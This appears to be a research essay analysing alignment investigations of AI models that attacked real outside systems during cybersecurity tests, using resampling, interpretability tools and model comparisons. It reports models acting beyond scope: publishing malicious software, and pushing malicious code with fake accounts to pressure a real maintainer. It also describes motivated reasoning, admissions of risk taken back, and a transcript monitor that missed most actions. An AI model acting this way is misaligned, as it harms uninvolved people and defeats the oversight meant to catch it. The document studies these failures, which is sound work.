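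Anthropic started by reading the models' reasoning. Mythos 5 usually called its surroundings a simulation, and when outside security scanners installed its software, it took the scanners for part of the exercise. It once wrote that publishing the software on the real site would be a real attack and unacceptable, but then concluded with fair confidence that the site was simulated. Models don't write down everything that affects what they do, so their reasoning is only partial evidence.

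To check whether Mythos 5 could recognise the evidence, Anthropic showed separate copies of the model each result from the transcript on its own and asked whether it came from a real or a simulated system. The copies judged 79% of the results to be evidence of a real system. During the run, the model had clearly judged only about 1% to be evidence of a real system, had described 72% as part of the simulation, and had ignored the question for the other 27%.

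Mythos 5 could therefore recognize real results. But the gap doesn't by itself prove bias, because the model had information during the run that the copies lacked. It had been told in its prompt that it had no internet access, and the network where it started really was simulated. Suppose each result is four times as likely to appear on the real internet as in a simulation. After one result, a copy that starts with even odds should put the chance that it is on the real internet at 80%, while a model that starts 99% sure of a simulation should put it at only about 4%. If the results are independent, though, five of them should raise the second model's estimate to about 91%.

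Mythos 5 became more insistent that its targets were simulated as evidence that they were real mounted. The best defence of its reasoning is that the results were not independent, since a good enough simulation would produce all of them.

Anthropic tracked this change by cutting the transcript off at many points and asking the model whether its actions might affect real systems. Just after the model committed to publishing the malicious software, it acknowledged in about 88% of its answers that they might. By action 250 of 1,881, the share had fallen to about 15%, and it was close to zero when the model published the software, around action 1,400. It jumped back to about 40% after a *compaction*, in which a summary replaces a transcript that has grown too long. This suggests that the answers depended partly on how the earlier text framed the situation.

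The model was also more likely to acknowledge possible harm when Anthropic described the question as a private note that the operators wouldn't see (27% of the time, compared with 13% when asked in the ordinary way). When the model admitted some risk and Anthropic asked why it was continuing, it took the admission back in 56% of cases and stopped or scaled down its actions in only 7%. In one exchange it put the chance that its target was real at 5%, then lowered this to 1% or 2% when challenged, although the challenge contained no new facts.

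Contradictory answers can't all be honest reports of one belief, but the contradiction doesn't show which one is honest. The wording of a question also affected the answers, and any question may make a model consider something it had been ignoring.

### Whether better evidence changed its behaviour

In its resampling experiments, Anthropic reran Mythos 5 from two points in the transcript, one where the model was only exploring and one just before it committed to publishing the software. Before each rerun, Anthropic added cues that the environment was real or simulated, such as genuine or fake security certificates.

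At the second point, the model wrote that its target might be real in about 11% of reruns, and cues that the target was real raised that share to about 88%. The share of reruns in which it acted outside the practice network stayed at about 45%. In one rerun, the model wrote that the site looked real, or was a very complete simulation, and that it was proceeding anyway.

Anthropic concluded that awareness of possible harm was not enough to deter the model. The model behaved the same whether the added cues pointed to real or simulated targets. This would show that it didn't care which they were only if the cues changed its belief, and another result suggests that they changed it very little. At the end of each rerun, Anthropic asked the model whether its actions might affect real people or systems. The model acknowledged such an effect in 10% of answers without added cues, 17% with cues of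 reality, and 3% with cues of a simulation. The margins of error for the first two figures overlap.

A model that does care about outsiders could behave in the same way. Suppose that finishing the task is worth $V$ to the model, that attacking real outsiders costs it $H$, and that it assigns probability $p$ to the outsiders being real. It carries on if

$$pH < V, \quad\text{or}\quad p < \frac{V}{H}.$$

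If $H$ is four times $V$, the model carries on whenever $p$ is below 25%. It therefore carries on whether $p$ is 10% or 17%, but stops if it is certain that the outsiders are real. Anthropic's figures are shares of answers, not probabilities, so they can't be put directly into this formula, but they don't rule out this explanation.

Mythos 5 changed course when the evidence was unambiguous. In another set of reruns, Anthropic added a line stating that the host was live on the public internet and not a replica. The model then never published the software by its original route, although in 22% of these reruns it looked for a simulated way to publish it. A model wholly indifferent to whether its targets were real would have had no reason to change course.

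"Recklessness" still seems a fair description, because a model that goes ahead despite a substantial chance of attacking strangers gives them little weight. But the reruns can't show how little, because a lower $p$ can offset a higher $H$, as in the coin example.

Anthropic inserted a reminder that only the systems named in the task were in scope. The model stopped in 90% of reruns when the reminder was the last thing it read, but in only 40% when three of its own turns followed the reminder. Without a reminder it never stopped. This result fits neither a false belief nor a settled goal. Three more turns of work gave the model no reason to doubt the rule, so its own recent activity seems to have made it less likely to follow the rule. Anthropic calls this a momentum effect, and saw the same pattern in the research model and Opus 4.7.

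Resampling also has limits as evidence. Each rerun starts from a transcript that may already contain misconduct, so the model may be continuing an established pattern. Edited transcripts can't perfectly reproduce the original environment.

### Activations translated into words

Anthropic also used a *natural language autoencoder* (NLA) to look for beliefs that Mythos 5 held but didn't write down. An NLA takes an activation and produces a paragraph in ordinary language describing what the activation represents.

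It combined this with the *template lens*, or T-lens, which averages the activations that come just before a single word in a large collection of text, then measures how closely one of the model's activations resembles that average. If an activation resembles the average for "probably", the model may be representing doubt even though it writes nothing doubtful.

In its reasoning for 234 actions, Mythos 5 explicitly called the environment simulated. For 44 of these (19%), the NLA's description suggested that the environment was real, although the surrounding text never raised that possibility. For example, while the model wrote that it was at a simulated payment page, the NLA described a real one. The T-lens showed slightly raised signals for words expressing uncertainty at 11.6% of positions in sentences that called the environment simulated, compared with 8.2% in matched text.

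Anthropic regards these findings as inconclusive on their own and only weak evidence that the model's statements didn't fully reflect its internal state. NLAs can produce false descriptions, and single-word scores are hard to interpret. The T-lens figure comes with a comparison, but the difference is small. The NLA figure would be more informative if we knew how often the NLA describes things as real when a model is in a simulation. "Real" is also ambiguous, since a payment page inside a convincing simulation may be real in the sense that it loads and works.

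Anthropic read the model's activations but did not report editing them to see whether the model would behave differently. Without such a test, even an accurate reading would not show that the model acted on the information.

Anthropic also used NLAs to look for signs that the model was making excuses. It examined 2,430 answers in which Mythos 5 called its actions harmless and its environment simulated. For 103 of them (4%), the NLA repeatedly gave descriptions such as "building a justification for continuing". But the model was writing an argument that its situation was simulated, so the NLA may only have been describing the text.

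### Two models that made different mistakes

Mythos 5 never systematically tested whether the internet it had reached was real. The internal research model did, and reasoned about the results for roughly 50,000 tokens. Some results, such as implausibly fast replies, did point to a simulation. The model concluded that it was inside a replica of the entire internet.

This model judged 31% of the evidence to be a sign of the real internet, 38% to be a sign of a simulation, and 24% to be ambiguous. A separate copy that saw each piece on its own judged 66% to be a sign of the real internet. When Anthropic reran the deliberation, the model reached the wrong conclusion 75% of the time. Unlike Mythos 5, it admitted at least some bias every time Anthropic asked.

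The research model eventually recognised the name of a real company and stopped its attack. This may have been luck, because when Anthropic reran the model from that moment, it stopped within ten actions only 5.5% of the time. If each further ten actions carried an independent 5.5% chance of stopping, the model would have an even chance of stopping within about 120 actions, but if its decisions were closely linked, it might never stop. Anthropic doesn't know which is closer to the truth.

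What the model wrote about its target strongly affected what it did next. It stopped in every rerun when Anthropic started its reasoning with a statement that the situation was real, and in none when the statement called the internet simulated. A neutral opening raised the stopping rate from 5.5% to 14%, so inserting text had some effect regardless of its content.

These results support the mistaken-belief explanation better than anything found in Mythos 5, because the research model left its targets alone once its reasoning included a statement that they were real. But words placed in a model's own reasoning influence it more than ordinary evidence does, since the model tends to continue whatever argument it has begun. In other reruns, Anthropic showed the model only unambiguous evidence that the internet was real. The model never attacked its original targets, but it always started looking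 for others that might be simulated.

Opus 4.7 knew that its target was real. When Anthropic asked whether the company existed, 89% of its answers were yes. But in 75% of its answers it said it had permission to access the company's system, and in the rest it said it was unsure. It thought the company had probably made an arrangement with the organisers, because the exercise network could reach the company's site and the names matched.

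| What Anthropic added to the transcript | Reruns in which Opus 4.7 acted against the company |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 69% |
| A record showing that the company had existed for years | 67% |
| A notice on the company's system that access was not permitted | 23% |
| A message from the operator prohibiting access | 0% |

Most of the remaining 23% were reruns in which the model only read pages or data. If Anthropic had tested only the evidence that the company was real, Opus 4.7 would have seemed indifferent to harming outsiders. Its decision depended instead on its belief that it had permission. An edit can therefore fail to change behaviour because it targets the wrong belief, which is another reason for caution about the cues that failed to deter Mythos 5.

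Opus 4.7 was also careless about permission. It questioned its authorisation in only 1.5% of reruns. But when Anthropic asked who had authorised it and whether that covered a real company's live system, it always conceded that it had no authorisation.

### The attack on a software maintainer

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) had a separate incident in July, in a test where it had deliberately given models internet access. AISI ran one challenge 122 times with several models and found 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations. Mythos 5 took 17 of them. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model took such actions in 9 of its 43 runs. In the worst run, it submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to press the maintainer to accept it. AISI's *Investigating alignment failures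 in AISI's incident* (2026) reports that no real-world harm resulted.

Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) reported that AISI was still unsure in August how far the model had believed it was in a fictional test. AISI and Anthropic each published a study of the question on 23 October.

*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, an AISI study by Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), tested the model by editing the summaries it receives after compaction. The researchers summarised the transcript up to just before the model submitted its code. They removed words such as "persona" that wrongly described the maintainer as simulated, then added up to 16 pieces of information indicating that the maintainer was a real person unconnected with the test. The model continued from the edited summary for up to 50 turns while another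 program simulated the results of its actions. Separately, the researchers asked the model direct questions about the maintainer.

After about four additions, Mythos 5 answered more often than not that an attack would harm a real person and was out of scope. With all 16 additions, it still continued the attack in all 25 runs. When the researchers also added a section with an instruction not to attack, it stopped in 22 of 25 runs. They counted preparing for an attack as continuing it.

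This is stronger evidence of indifference than Anthropic's reruns, because the model's answers show that it had taken in the facts. But the model answered the questions in separate runs from those in which it continued the task, and it may not have considered those facts while working. Across the models tested, only 11% to 57% of the runs that continued the attack contained any reasoning about harm to real people or systems.

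The size of the mismatch also depends on what the models are asked. Six of the seven models in the main comparison often attacked in situations where they said attacking would harm a real person. When Järviniemi and colleagues asked only whether the maintainer was real, they found a clear mismatch in just three models (Mythos 5, Opus 4.8 and Opus 5).

#### Bad arguments that all point one way

Järviniemi and colleagues then examined the models' reasons for calling the maintainer simulated and listed 15 kinds of argument that they considered clearly invalid. In 90% of its answers, Mythos 5 cited a project file containing instructions for an AI coding assistant and took it as a sign that the maintainer was an AI agent or a planted character. Many human programmers use such assistants, so the file doesn't help distinguish a real maintainer from a simulated one.

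In 34% of its answers, the model argued that a fair exercise must have a reliable solution, so the maintainer had to be part of the exercise. This assumes that attacking the maintainer was the intended solution, which is the point in question. In 21%, it noted that the project matched the theme of the exercise, although it had found the project by searching for that theme.

Mythos 5 gave more invalid arguments than any other model the researchers tested, including less capable Claude models, so a lack of general ability doesn't explain them. Every invalid argument they saw supported the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated, which would allow the model to continue. They take this as evidence of "motivated reasoning", probably driven by a tendency to complete assigned tasks.

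The one-sidedness is suggestive, but an honest but overconfident model might show it too. People who are sure of a conclusion often accept poor arguments for it even when they have nothing to gain.

#### A hundred invented challenges

To find out whether the July attack was an isolated case, Järviniemi and colleagues tested eight models on 100 simulated challenges. Each model started from a summary of failed attempts and had a specified target, but it could also go after people and projects outside the exercise.

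| Model | Runs in which it tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider | Main reason it gave when it held back |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Harmful or out of scope |
| Opus 4.8 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Harmful or out of scope |
| Opus 5 | 1% | Harmful or out of scope |
| Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Harmful or out of scope |
| Opus 5.5 | 0% | Harmful or out of scope |
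| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Practical obstacles |

GPT-5.5 and Opus 5.5 both have a rate of 0%, but GPT-5.5 might attack if doing so were easier. GPT-6 Astra's rate is hard to interpret because the model correctly wrote in 89% of runs that its results were fabricated. Most of the other models described the outside services as real more often than as simulated.

### Why newer models attacked less

Opus 5, Mythos 5.1 and Opus 5.5 attacked far less often than Mythos 5. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), Anthropic and AISI agree that Mythos 5 was the most aggressive model they tested, but disagree about whether the newer models improved because of better training or because they recognised they were being evaluated.

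Anthropic's September assessment contains evidence that better training can reduce biased reasoning. The company had early versions of exercises that make a task impossible and reward the model only for accepting that it is impossible. It left them out of the final training of Mythos 5, partly because they seemed to make the model lazy, and now considers the omission a mistake. It later took a copy of Mythos 5 from midway through training and trained it with a broader set of these exercises. On a scale from 1 to 10, where higher means more biased reasoning, this copy averaged about 2.8 and the released Mythos 5 about 4.1. Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 averaged below 2.

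Järviniemi and colleagues don't rule out that better training made the newer Claude models behave better, but say they can't be confident that it did. In 2% of runs, Mythos 5 considered that the challenge might be a test of its alignment, meaning whether it would act as intended. The newer Claude models considered this much more often, and models that suspect such a test generally don't attack. The newer models' better behaviour may therefore not carry over to situations they take to be ordinary work.

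Attacking seems harmless to a model that thinks its targets are simulated, but a model that thinks someone is checking whether it will respect limits has a reason to hold back. In Anthropic's own simulated version of the incidents, Mythos 5 did something severely harmful in 82% of runs, compared with 31% for Opus 5 and 33% for Mythos 5.1. Whenever the two newer models did severe harm, they had stated that the environment was simulated. They reached this conclusion less often than Mythos 5, and were less likely to do severe harm when they did reach it.

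Anthropic's experiment with the extra exercises is good evidence that training can reduce biased reasoning. But Anthropic measured the bias in simulations, and the exercises might also have made the model better at recognising tests. Replays of the real incidents avoid some of this problem because the earlier results in them came from the real internet. At the point where Mythos 5 committed to publishing its software, Mythos 5 held back in about 23% of replays, Mythos 5.1 in about 85%, and Opus 5 in all of them. But in replays of the research model's incident, Opus 5 almost never held back. Each of these replays lasted a single turn and began from another model's actions.

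Researchers could make the comparison fairer by suppressing the newer models' belief that they are being tested, as Anthropic did with Claude Sonnet 4.5. If the newer models still attacked less than Mythos 5, recognising tests couldn't fully explain the difference.

### Beliefs that serve a goal

A *motivated belief* is one that an agent holds partly because it serves a goal. Such beliefs make it harder to separate mistaken beliefs from divergent goals, because the agent is wrong about the facts and its goal contributed to the error.

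Suppose a model starts with even odds that its target is real or simulated. It then finds ten independent clues. Seven favour a real target by three to one, and three favour a simulated one by three to one. An unbiased model ends up with odds of $3^{7-3}=81$ to 1 that the target is real. A biased model might count each unwelcome clue at a quarter of its strength. Its odds are then

$$3^{7/4-3}=3^{-1.25}\approx 0.25,$$

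which is a probability of about 20%. This model has made an error about the facts, and it may be sincere.

A delivery robot that prefers short trips might read every smudged label as the nearer of two possible addresses. If an engineer gives it a clear address, it drives there, so the usual test points to a mistaken belief. But the robot will misread the next smudged label in the same way unless the engineer changes how it weighs evidence or how strongly it prefers short trips.

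Anthropic's models showed a similar pattern. The research model abandoned its targets when it found unambiguous evidence that they were real, but then looked for new ones that it could call simulated. When Anthropic asked the model whether it would go ahead if it knew for certain that its target was real, it answered no 225 times out of 300. In 210 of those 225 cases, it carried on anyway, usually arguing that the target was simulated or narrowing what it planned to do.

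A less troubling explanation for the preference for simulations is that much of a model's training takes place in simulated environments, so a model that is unsure where it is may reasonably guess that it is in another one. In about 0.025% of Mythos 5's training episodes, it justified reckless or dishonest behaviour by saying that a website or application was simulated, and it was right that it was simulated. A model that made the same guess about a real system would be mistaken because its training experience was unrepresentative. But this explanation doesn't easily account for why Mythos 5 acknowledged possible harm more often in private, since privacy has no bearing on whether the internet is real.

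Järviniemi and colleagues suggest that training may favour motivated beliefs directly, by rewarding models whose reasoning reaches whatever conclusion lets them finish a task. Anthropic found mild forms of biased reasoning in a few percent of training episodes. The most common form was deciding that a violation was acceptable because the automatic check wouldn't detect it. If training steadily rewarded these forms, one would expect them to become more common as it went on, but they didn't. Anthropic has not found a single root cause.

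Motivated beliefs also make models harder to monitor. One of Anthropic's monitoring systems, which uses a language model to read transcripts, flagged only about 1% of Mythos 5's actions because Mythos 5's reasoning led the system to treat the environment as simulated. When Anthropic removed the reasoning but kept the actions and their results, the system flagged about 50%.

The best way to detect a motivated belief is to change what the agent gains from it while keeping the evidence the same. Anthropic came close to this when it offered the research model a way to end its task without a penalty if the environment had failed. The model took the offer in every rerun within four turns of finding that its original target had shut down. In reruns that started while it was deliberating about the internet, it took the offer within ten turns 40% of the time. A further step would be to count how often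 the model still concluded that the internet was simulated when it had this offer. If that rate fell well below the usual 75%, pressure to finish the task would be the likely cause of the belief.

Researchers could also reverse the incentive by giving a model the same mixed evidence but a harmless task that it can complete only if its surroundings are real, such as getting a message to an actual person. A model that has merely learned to expect simulations would still say it was in one, while a model with motivated beliefs would be more inclined to say the person was real.
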